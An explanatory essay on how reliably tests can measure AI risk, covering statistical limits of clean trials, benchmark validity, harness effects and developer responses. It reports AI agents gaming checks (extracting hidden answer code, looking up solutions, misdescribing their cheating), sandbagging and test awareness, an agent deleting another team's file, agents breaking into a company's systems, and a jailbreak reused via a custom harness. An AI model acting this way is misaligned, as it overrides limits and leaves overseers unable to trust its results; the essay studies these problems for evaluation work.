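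One verified recipe shows that the model can produce it, however many clean trials came before. Suppose that testers in the invented example check every alarm so carefully that they wrongly flag only one safe model in 1,000. A failed test then raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 10 per cent to 98.5 per cent, but a pass still leaves it at 4.3 per cent. Careful checking therefore helps testers confirm a danger, but to rule one out they need a test that dangerous models rarely pass.

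### Why attackers break the rule

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Trials are not fully independent when testers write many requests from one template, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. By Kaur's approximation, if the 520 requests came in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would carry about as much information as 150 independent requests. Statisticians can account for some of this dependence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes in its calculation how confident an assessor is that one failure makes the next more or less likely.

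An attacker is a much bigger problem. Suppose a filter fails for one phrasing in a million. Ordinary users will almost never use that phrasing, and 3 million clean trials with ordinary requests would give a good estimate of their experience. But an attacker adjusts the wording after each refusal, so the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next. Once a phrasing works, the attacker can reuse it and share it with others, for whom the filter may fail nearly every time. Kaur shows that a clean result puts no upper bound on harm in use unless something links the test requests to the real ones.

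Testers can hire their own attackers, but they have to count each attacker's whole campaign as one trial, because each attempt is informed by the last. Kaur warns that counting an expert's hundred attempts as a hundred trials is the most likely way to misuse the statistics in the evaluator's favour. A second trial requires a different person to start from scratch. If ten campaigns all fail, the upper bound on the chance that another like them succeeds is about 26 per cent.

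A single campaign by skilled attackers can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed requests. If the attackers would break 90 per cent of unsafe systems and only 10 per cent of safe ones, one clean campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 requests to provide equally strong evidence when distinguishing a failure rate of one in 1,000 from half that rate. If the attackers would also break 85 per cent of the safe systems, a clean campaign reduces the odds by only a third. These percentages are illustrative, and testers would have to measure the real ones before relying on a clean result.

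### Proving very high reliability

Aviation engineers worked through much of this problem before anyone tested a chatbot. Their limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours is less excessive than it may look. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have roughly a one in ten chance of at least one such failure from a single system, and each aircraft has many systems.

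In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test software to such a standard. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, which would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before its first failure. Waiting for that failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

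Butler and Finelli then examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement so far. They applied this to data on six programs and estimated that finding the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program. The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that most of them agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two of them fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that ordinary testing cannot show that failures are independent when failure rates are this low. If two versions failed together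 once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably miss it.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayes' rule. They considered an observer with no useful prior knowledge of a program, who has watched it run for $t_0$ hours without failing. Using a flat prior for the failure rate, they found that the chance of its surviving another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

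If $t$ equals $t_0$, this probability is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand without failure, but only about a 0.1 per cent chance of running for a million.

A stronger prior helps, but then most of the final confidence comes from the prior. In one of their examples, an observer sees a program run for a thousand hours and ends up with even odds that it will run for a million. The observer had to start with a 46 per cent belief that it would, so the test added four percentage points.

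Cars need much less reliability than aircraft software, but demonstrating it would still take a very large amount of driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars do cause some deaths but are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have a good chance of demonstrating the difference.

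The problem only arises for rare events. In the same report, 3.9 million miles without an injury are enough to assess the injury rate, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash, about a month of driving, are enough to assess the rate of reported crashes.

### Can more trials or other evidence fill the gap?

Running more tests doesn't help a decision-maker if the results arrive after the decision. In an exchange on an engineering mailing list, Derek Jones asked why RAND had imagined only 100 cars, when 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, answered that RAND was asking what evidence could justify letting cars onto the roads in large numbers. Jones's 100,000 cars would already be on the roads, so their record would come too late for that decision.

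AI developers are better placed in this respect because they can run thousands of copies of a model before releasing it. Butler and Finelli considered a similar case, calculating that even extreme reliability takes only about 16 months to test if a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. But *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looks back at the pair's earlier paper, notes that cheap computing shifts the doubt to whether the test equipment is realistic and whether the method of judging the outputs is right. For a chatbot, a person or a program has to grade 3 million answers. If the grader misses half of all dangerous answers at random, the upper bound doubles. If it never recognises a certain kind of poison, the clean result gives no bound for that kind.

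Another option is to count something more common than the harm. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and air bags will protect people whether a person or a computer is driving. He estimated that about a million miles would be enough. Thomas (2016), in the same discussion, added that the cars would have to face the same conditions as the human drivers they were compared with, and equally often. The chemistry company does much the same as Bishop when it counts usable recipes instead of poisonings. This makes testing feasible, but the company then relies on its estimate of how many recipes lead to attacks.

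The most developed reply is to combine tests with earlier evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reworks the RAND problem using conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, then takes the most pessimistic prior compatible with it and updates that prior with the test results. With this belief, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95 per cent confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor starts with only 10 per cent confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million miles, well above RAND's 275 million.

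The saving comes from the starting odds. An assessor who is 90 per cent confident begins at 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, so the clean miles only have to double the odds, roughly. This takes

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(19/9)}{p} \approx \frac{0.75}{p}$$

trials instead of $3/p$. The developer in the invented example was in the same position, starting 90 per cent sure that its model was safe and needing to be 95 per cent sure before it could drop the safeguards.

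The conclusion then depends on whether the assessor has good grounds for that 90 per cent. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that these could come from a simple backup system that stops the vehicle safely and contains no machine learning, so engineers can verify it by established methods. Aviation regulators likewise look at how software was designed and checked as well as how it performs. But a good development record adds only limited confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is 92 per cent after ten successes. They expected that combining such a record with a long test without failures would increase confidence somewhat, but nowhere near enough for the strictest requirements.

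*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining AI evaluations with other evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts update as information arrives. Its case study is phishing, which is common enough to generate plenty of data, whereas analysts would have much less data on rare catastrophes.

Engineers still disagree about what to conclude. Some of Littlewood and Strigini's colleagues think that assigning probabilities to design faults is dangerous self-deception and that people should concentrate on better practices. Others have argued for certifying software without a numerical case because a one-in-a-billion chance of failure is impossible to prove. Littlewood and Strigini reject both positions, because choosing between practices still requires judging which leaves a lower chance of failure.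 They also deny having set a universal limit on what testing can prove, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. That seems right, and it allows strong claims about simple, stable systems.

AI models are complex and unstable, and after every update it is unclear whether the old results still apply. Zhao and colleagues worked out an example for cars in which the first version has driven its 69 million clean miles. If the maker is 99 per cent sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million clean miles. If the maker is only 80 per cent sure, the new version needs about 170 million, more than twice as many as the first. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, address the related problem of a car that moves to a different environment by giving its earlier record less weight.

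## Why are AI systems hard to measure?

To calculate how informative a test result is, a developer needs a sound test with known error rates, and AI developers rarely have one. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the problem to the systems themselves in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*. Developers deliberately leave the uses of a chatbot open, so testers struggle to decide what to measure. A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question. Some people talk to a chatbot for months, which may affect them in ways that no short test would reveal.

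An inaccurate score can distort the risk estimate in either direction. If a capability test scores a model too high, the model looks more dangerous than it is, and the developer may pay for unnecessary safeguards. An inflated score on a safeguard test makes the model look safer than it is.

### Tests that stand for something else

Suppose the chatbot company uses a multiple-choice chemistry exam to judge whether its model could help a beginner make a poison. The exam could overstate the risk if the model scores well by matching phrases from textbooks but can't help a beginner whose reaction has gone wrong. It could also understate the risk if the model gives correct answers but loses marks because they are in the wrong format.

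Validity is how far a test supports the conclusions people draw from it. For abstract qualities such as reasoning or harmlessness, researchers call this construct validity. Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmark designers address construct validity. The study began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. An AI model narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected the 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

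Of the papers, 78 per cent defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. More than a quarter took at least some of their tasks from easily available data, which can distort results in ways that are hard to spot. For example, a maths exam written for students without calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles large numbers. Only 53 per cent of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure.

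These percentages are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out tests that companies developed without formal peer review, so it is only indirect evidence about the tests that trigger safeguards in frontier safety frameworks.

Psychologists have long had a way to check what a test measures. Its scores should agree with scores from other tests of the same trait (convergent validity) and should not track scores from tests of unrelated traits too closely (discriminant validity). If models' scores on the chemistry exam exactly tracked their reading comprehension scores, the exam might mostly be measuring reading. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this method to 56 AI benchmarks.

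### Small changes that move the score

A test is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when testers repeat it or change it slightly. A language model's output is partly random and depends on how a request is phrased. The resulting error has no fixed direction, unless someone runs several versions of a test and reports only the most convenient result.

A model's cheating rate means little unless the tester also publishes the instructions, because their wording can change the rate. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs for cheating, such as looking up the solution online. Models cheated 33 per cent of the time under the original instructions. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate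 fell to 8.5 per cent, although four models cheated more when told not to.

Chance matters too. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model gets 70 out of 100 questions right, the margin of error is 9 percentage points either way, so another model that gets 75 right may be no better. Bean and colleagues found that only 16 per cent of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

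Even published scores can change within hours. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement included scores for competing models. Fortune (2026) compared saved copies and found that the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on one test was 87.8 per cent at 2:23 p.m., 78 per cent by 5:17 p.m. and 83 per cent the next day. With a capability threshold of 80 per cent on that test, the model would have been above it, then below it, then above it again. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* identifies the test as FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. It also reports that the score of OpenAI's Sol model on another benchmark, ExploitBench, rose from 5.5 to 11.5 per cent because the new figure came from a reasoning setting that customers cannot buy. OpenAI told Fortune that it always verifies results before publication and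 that changes between a draft and the final version are normal, but this does not explain the changes made after publication.

### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

An evaluation that fails to elicit a model's full capabilities understates the risk. A common cause is the harness, the software that gives the model tools and keeps track of what it has done.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 13.3 per cent on the public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves once the record grew long, so the model had to work out each game afresh at every turn.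 OpenAI switched on two settings, one that kept the reasoning and another that summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score rose to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

OpenAI wanted a higher score, but ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, later found a similar effect. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that preserves its reasoning. The higher score also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000.

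The right score depends on the question. ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet, whose reply appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, considers it fair to use general settings that are available to any customer, but rules out a harness built for the benchmark. That rule is sensible for a contest but would be a poor one for a test of dangerous abilities, because attackers can build whatever harness they like. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards and built a custom harness that reused it automatically on every harmful request.

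A model's score also depends on how much computing time it is given. In another AISI test, of long hacking tasks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance within a given limit rather than as the most the model can do. Its GPT-5.6 system card, the document released with the model, replaces single scores with curves that show how results improve with more reasoning effort.

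A low success rate can also mislead if attempts are cheap. Suppose a model completes an attack in 5 per cent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, someone who makes 20 of them has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. At $10 an attempt, a success would cost $200 on average. OpenAI therefore suggests that testers report the expected cost of a success alongside the success rate.

### Tests that become too easy

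A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. This can happen very quickly. When the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2 per cent of the problems. Less than two years later, Fable 5.1 solved about 80 per cent, allowing for OpenAI's revisions. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43 per cent. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent, and in early September Astra scored 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

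Saturation hides further progress, so people will underestimate the risk if they take a flat line of high scores to mean that models have stopped improving. It is a particular problem for developers who want to rule out a danger. If a model fails an easy chemistry exam despite the testers' best efforts to get it to pass, it probably can't guide anyone through making a poison. If it passes, the exam was too easy to settle the question, and the developer needs a harder test that is closer to the real task, which nobody can safely perform.

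Harder tests also tend to cost more. Weidinger and colleagues note that researchers could run some older benchmarks on a laptop in a few hours. In 2022, a single run of HELM, a broad collection of tests from Stanford University, on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees and took 20,000 hours of processor time, even though two companies provided their models for free.

### Answers that the model has already seen

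Developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text, which may include a public benchmark's questions and answers, or close copies of them. This is called contamination, and it can happen without anyone trying to cheat. Bean and colleagues found that 43 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed reused material from earlier benchmarks, which makes it more likely that models have seen it. They cite GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Models do significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, which suggests that some of their success on GSM8K came from memory.

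Contamination can also be indirect. If researchers keep the training methods that raise scores on a popular benchmark and drop the others, their methods gradually become suited to that benchmark, even if no model is trained on the questions.

In a capability test, contamination usually makes the risk look larger than it is. This matters less when the knowledge itself is dangerous, because a chatbot that has memorised a recipe for a poison can pass it on just as well as one that worked it out. Contamination is a bigger problem when testers want to know whether a model could design a new poison, since remembered answers are not evidence that it can.

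In safeguard tests, the error has the opposite effect and can make a model look safer than it is. The 520 harmful requests in AdvBench are public, so a developer may have trained its model, perhaps unintentionally, to refuse them. The model would then pass the test but might still answer an unpublished harmful request. The obvious remedy is to keep the questions private, and Bean and colleagues also recommend checking whether models have already seen the source material.

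### Cheating on the task

Developers often train AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, by rewarding them for passing automatic checks. An agent can sometimes pass a check without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating, though neither term necessarily implies that the agent intends to deceive.

Cheating can make a capability score almost meaningless. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more than any other public model that METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

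| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Each way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes rewards a skill the tasks were not about. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend in AI to judge that the model was below OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement.

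Undetected cheating may also have inflated older results. An earlier audit by NIST, the American standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3 per cent of logs from Cybench, a widely used hacking benchmark. Kouremetis used exercises from the same benchmark and, under the original instructions, found cheating in 37 per cent of successful runs. Models appeared to succeed 41.5 per cent of the time, but without the cheating the figure was 26.1 per cent. Cheating had raised some models' scores as much as fivefold.

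Cheating is hard to detect because a model's own account of what it did is unreliable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked tried to cheat in hacking tests. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and they often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI used another AI model to search the records for cheating, and treats the rates as minimums because the search may have missed cases.

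The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates for individual models, including 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, each based on 475 runs. The margin of error for a difference between two such rates is about 4 points, so the 2.7-point gap between the two OpenAI models could be due to chance. The 5-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 is probably real if the runs were independent.

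Differences between models are much larger in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026. It covers how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of 20 models, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 per cent, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Two newer Google models, released within a week of each other, scored 8.0 and 18.6 per cent, so the rate can differ a lot even between models from one developer.

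Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broad. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. AISI would count this as cheating only if the file was outside the scope of the task or the rules forbade deleting it, so the two organisations' rates are not directly comparable. The scenarios also come from only 11 environments. Gray Swan ran each variant five times, which helps average out chance but does not test how the agents would behave in other kinds of work.

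*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes cheating easier to detect by deliberately building shortcuts into the tasks. A program can record when an agent takes one, without a person or another model having to interpret what happened. The method reliably counts how often agents take the planted shortcuts, but an agent may also find one that nobody planted.

A fall in detected cheating can mean that models are cheating less or that they are hiding it better. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said that it might become more worried if later models showed far less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A detected rate of 0.8 per cent is therefore not enough to show that a model is honest.

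### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If it leads the model to behave better in tests than in use, the tests understate the risk.

AISI met this problem when it tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), models acted as research assistants inside an AI company and had opportunities to do poor work on purpose. The researchers found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5 per cent of cases, or 36.3 per cent when it could reason before answering. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7 and 17.1 per cent. The drop is hard to interpret because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

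To make their tests more realistic, Souly and colleagues copied the tools and working patterns of Claude Code, a programming assistant, and used the kinds of tasks that AISI staff had given it. They showed models pairs of records, one from the test and one from real use, and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The sabotage scenarios remained easier to recognise. A sudden chance to undermine the training of its successor may suggest to a model that it is being tested, even if the software looks real.

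A model might also fail a capability test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's playbook describes how Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, looked for this in GPT-5.5. Apollo let the model know that high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge or cancel its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly, but its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test in 52 per cent of cases, and in none when Apollo gave it no motive to fail. The high scores are evidence against sandbagging, but the model's suspicion makes that evidence weaker.

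A model may also recognise a test without being able to game it. According to the news site Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what the testers wanted in one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, but in roughly 70 per cent of cases it was completely wrong about what they were measuring.

A model that always hides its aims is the hardest case for testers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, accepts that a model could in principle decide never to risk getting caught, and so behave well for many months, even after release. No amount of good behaviour would then show that the model was safe. Anthropic responds that earlier models were too weak to hide dangerous goals reliably, so it thinks it would have seen signs of any such goals, and it has seen none. If the new model came from a similar development process, it probably has no such goals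 either. This argument is reasonable and does not depend on the new model's test results, but it gets weaker the more the new model differs from its predecessors. Anthropic gave it less weight than before because Mythos Preview was an unusually large step up in ability.

### From the test to real use

Even a test with none of these faults may not predict what happens after release. For example, a model might write code that passes every test but that users often misunderstand and misapply. Weidinger and colleagues cite a finding that, by December 2023, fewer than 6 per cent of evaluations of generative AI had accounted for how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10 per cent for the wider context.

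Agents can also behave differently in groups than they do alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and just over 20,000 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too. When it showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

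A company that tests one agent at a time and then uses hundreds together could therefore badly underestimate how often they will cheat. But Vaid's experiments are also tests, and real teams of agents may have more varied work and better supervision. Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because they may leave out obstacles that an attacker would face, such as obtaining the ingredients.

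Weidinger and colleagues argue that developers should use what they learn after release to correct their earlier tests. They compare this to the history of the thermometer. Early thermometers gave different readings, and scientists learned more about temperature by working to make them agree. Weidinger and colleagues also want shared testing tools and well-funded institutions, like those in other industries. AI testers have less time to refine their tests than thermometer makers had, because a benchmark may be obsolete within months.

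### Matching the evidence to the claim

Many of these problems are easier to manage if testers first decide exactly what they want to claim. *Measurement to Meaning* offers a framework for this, based on measurement theory, the study of how to justify claims about what observations represent. One question it covers is whether strong maths results show broad reasoning ability or just skill at maths tests.

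The same approach works for the chemistry chatbot. Suppose it scores 80 per cent on the exam. If the company claims only that the model would score about 80 per cent again, a few repeat runs are enough. To claim that the model knows hazardous chemistry, the company has to show that the questions cover the subject and that the model answered them without cheating. To claim that the model could help a beginner make a poison, it needs evidence, perhaps from an uplift study with harmless chemicals, that exam scores predict what people can do with a model's help. If the score is low and the company claims that the model lacks the ability, it also has to show that the testers tried hard enough to elicit it and that the model did not deliberately underperform.

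OpenAI's playbook gives similar advice for tests of agents, and links the set-up to the claim:

- **What can this model do?** Testers should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user might have.
- **Which of these models is better?** Every model should get the same tasks, scoring and budget, with the same harness or a fixed set of harnesses.
- **Do the safeguards hold?** Testers should mount the strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could manage.

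A test report should describe the set-up, the budget and any checks for cheating, refusals, contamination, faulty tasks and sandbagging, because these can affect the result. For example, removing successes that came from cheating cut METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6.

The advice is sound, but OpenAI stands to benefit from it. OpenAI asks evaluators to test its models at least once with Codex, its own programming product, and stronger set-ups tend to make its models look better. The playbook also doesn't settle how outsiders should test for dangerous tendencies, the tests that evaluation awareness undermines most.

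Some of the remedies conflict. A standard harness makes scores comparable but may hide what a model can do. Private questions prevent contamination but make it harder for other researchers to check the test. Harsh warnings against cheating produce cleaner capability scores but make it harder to learn how often a model would cheat without them. A developer may therefore need separate tests for questions that seem to need only one score.

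| Weakness | Effect on the score | Error in the estimated risk | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor validity | Reflects something other than the quality of interest | Unclear | Compare with related and unrelated tests |
| Poor reliability | Changes with wording, settings and chance | Unclear | Repeat runs, vary the wording and report margins of error |
| Incomplete elicitation | Too low for the model's ability or the attack's strength | Understated | Use stronger harnesses and larger budgets |
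| Saturation | Stays near the maximum | Understated if people assume that progress has stopped | Write harder tests |
| Contamination | Too high | Overstated in capability tests, understated in safeguard tests | Use private or newly written tasks |
| Cheating | Too high if cheats count as successes, possibly too low if they count as failures | Unclear | Review the records, plant detectable shortcuts and report results both ways |
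| Evaluation awareness | Shows better behaviour than in real use | Understated | Make tests more realistic and examine the model's reasoning |
| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | Understated | Compare results with and without a motive to fail |
| Gap between test and use | Does not carry over to real conditions | Unclear | Study users and teams of agents, and monitor after release |

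## What do developers do when tests cannot rule a danger in or out?

Because tests can go wrong in so many ways, a developer can finish testing a model and still not know whether it has crossed a capability threshold. The developer can then apply the stricter safeguards anyway, ask experts for their judgement, or look for better evidence, though this last option usually takes longer than the release schedule allows. Developers have tried all three since 2025.

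### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

When Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), each with its own safeguards. A model needed level 3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model had been far enough below this threshold not to need them, but that Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the tasks used as proxies for weapons work. Some outside red-teamers told the company that Opus 4 performed in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested.

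Anthropic had also run a small uplift study. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The study measured how good a plan people could write, not whether they could carry it out. The Stack reports that the red-teamers saw substantially more risk at certain points on the way to a weapon, but that the model also made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

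Anthropic could not show whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it released the model with the level 3 safeguards, a step it called "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). The most important safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic aimed them mainly at universal jailbreaks, tricks that reliably get past a model's protections, because building a weapon takes many exchanges over a long period and a single leaked fact is of little use. It also paid people to report jailbreaks, exempted vetted organisations from some of the blocking, and tightened security around the model's weights. The classifiers used moderately more computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate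 requests.

Anthropic could act this quickly because it had started preparing the safeguards after the previous model, before it knew whether they would be necessary. If it had waited for a clear test result, it would have had no classifiers ready to use.

Even with this precaution, Anthropic still had to rule out the need for level 4 before releasing the model under level 3, and the evidence for that was not much better. According to the model's system card, Opus 4 scored 0.45 ± 0.08 on a set of "creative biology" questions, and the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41 ± 0.10. Anthropic took the similar scores as weak evidence that the ability had not risen sharply. It admitted that nobody knew what a passing score should be, and that comparing each model with the last can hide a gradual climb past a threshold. In another set of six computational biology tasks, Opus 4 was clearly below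 the bar on four, and models could score well on some tasks by looking up published answers. A biosecurity expert who questioned the model for two days thought it unlikely to help other experts to a worrying degree.

OpenAI also acted on biological risk before it had a clear answer. In June 2025, when its models were approaching but had not reached the "High" threshold, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and tighter security. A month later, the Future of Life Institute's survey listed no uplift trial by OpenAI or the five other developers it compared with Anthropic.

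### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI faced a more expensive version of the problem on 7 August 2026. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. It had rated earlier models no higher than High. A model is Critical if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

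- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks on them (known as zero-day exploits)
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI based the announcement on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, and called the results preliminary. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and encrypted weights. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and arranged for government agencies and some safety organisations to test the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing down a model specifically because of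 its hacking ability.

The slowdown was partial, and it overlapped with another one. OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test that did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, adds that the largest planned training run was still on hold and that many smaller jobs could not restart until engineers had moved them to safer environments. The new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it watched. OpenAI applied the same rule to the most serious kind of alarm as to the model as a whole, but with a much shorter deadline. Staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

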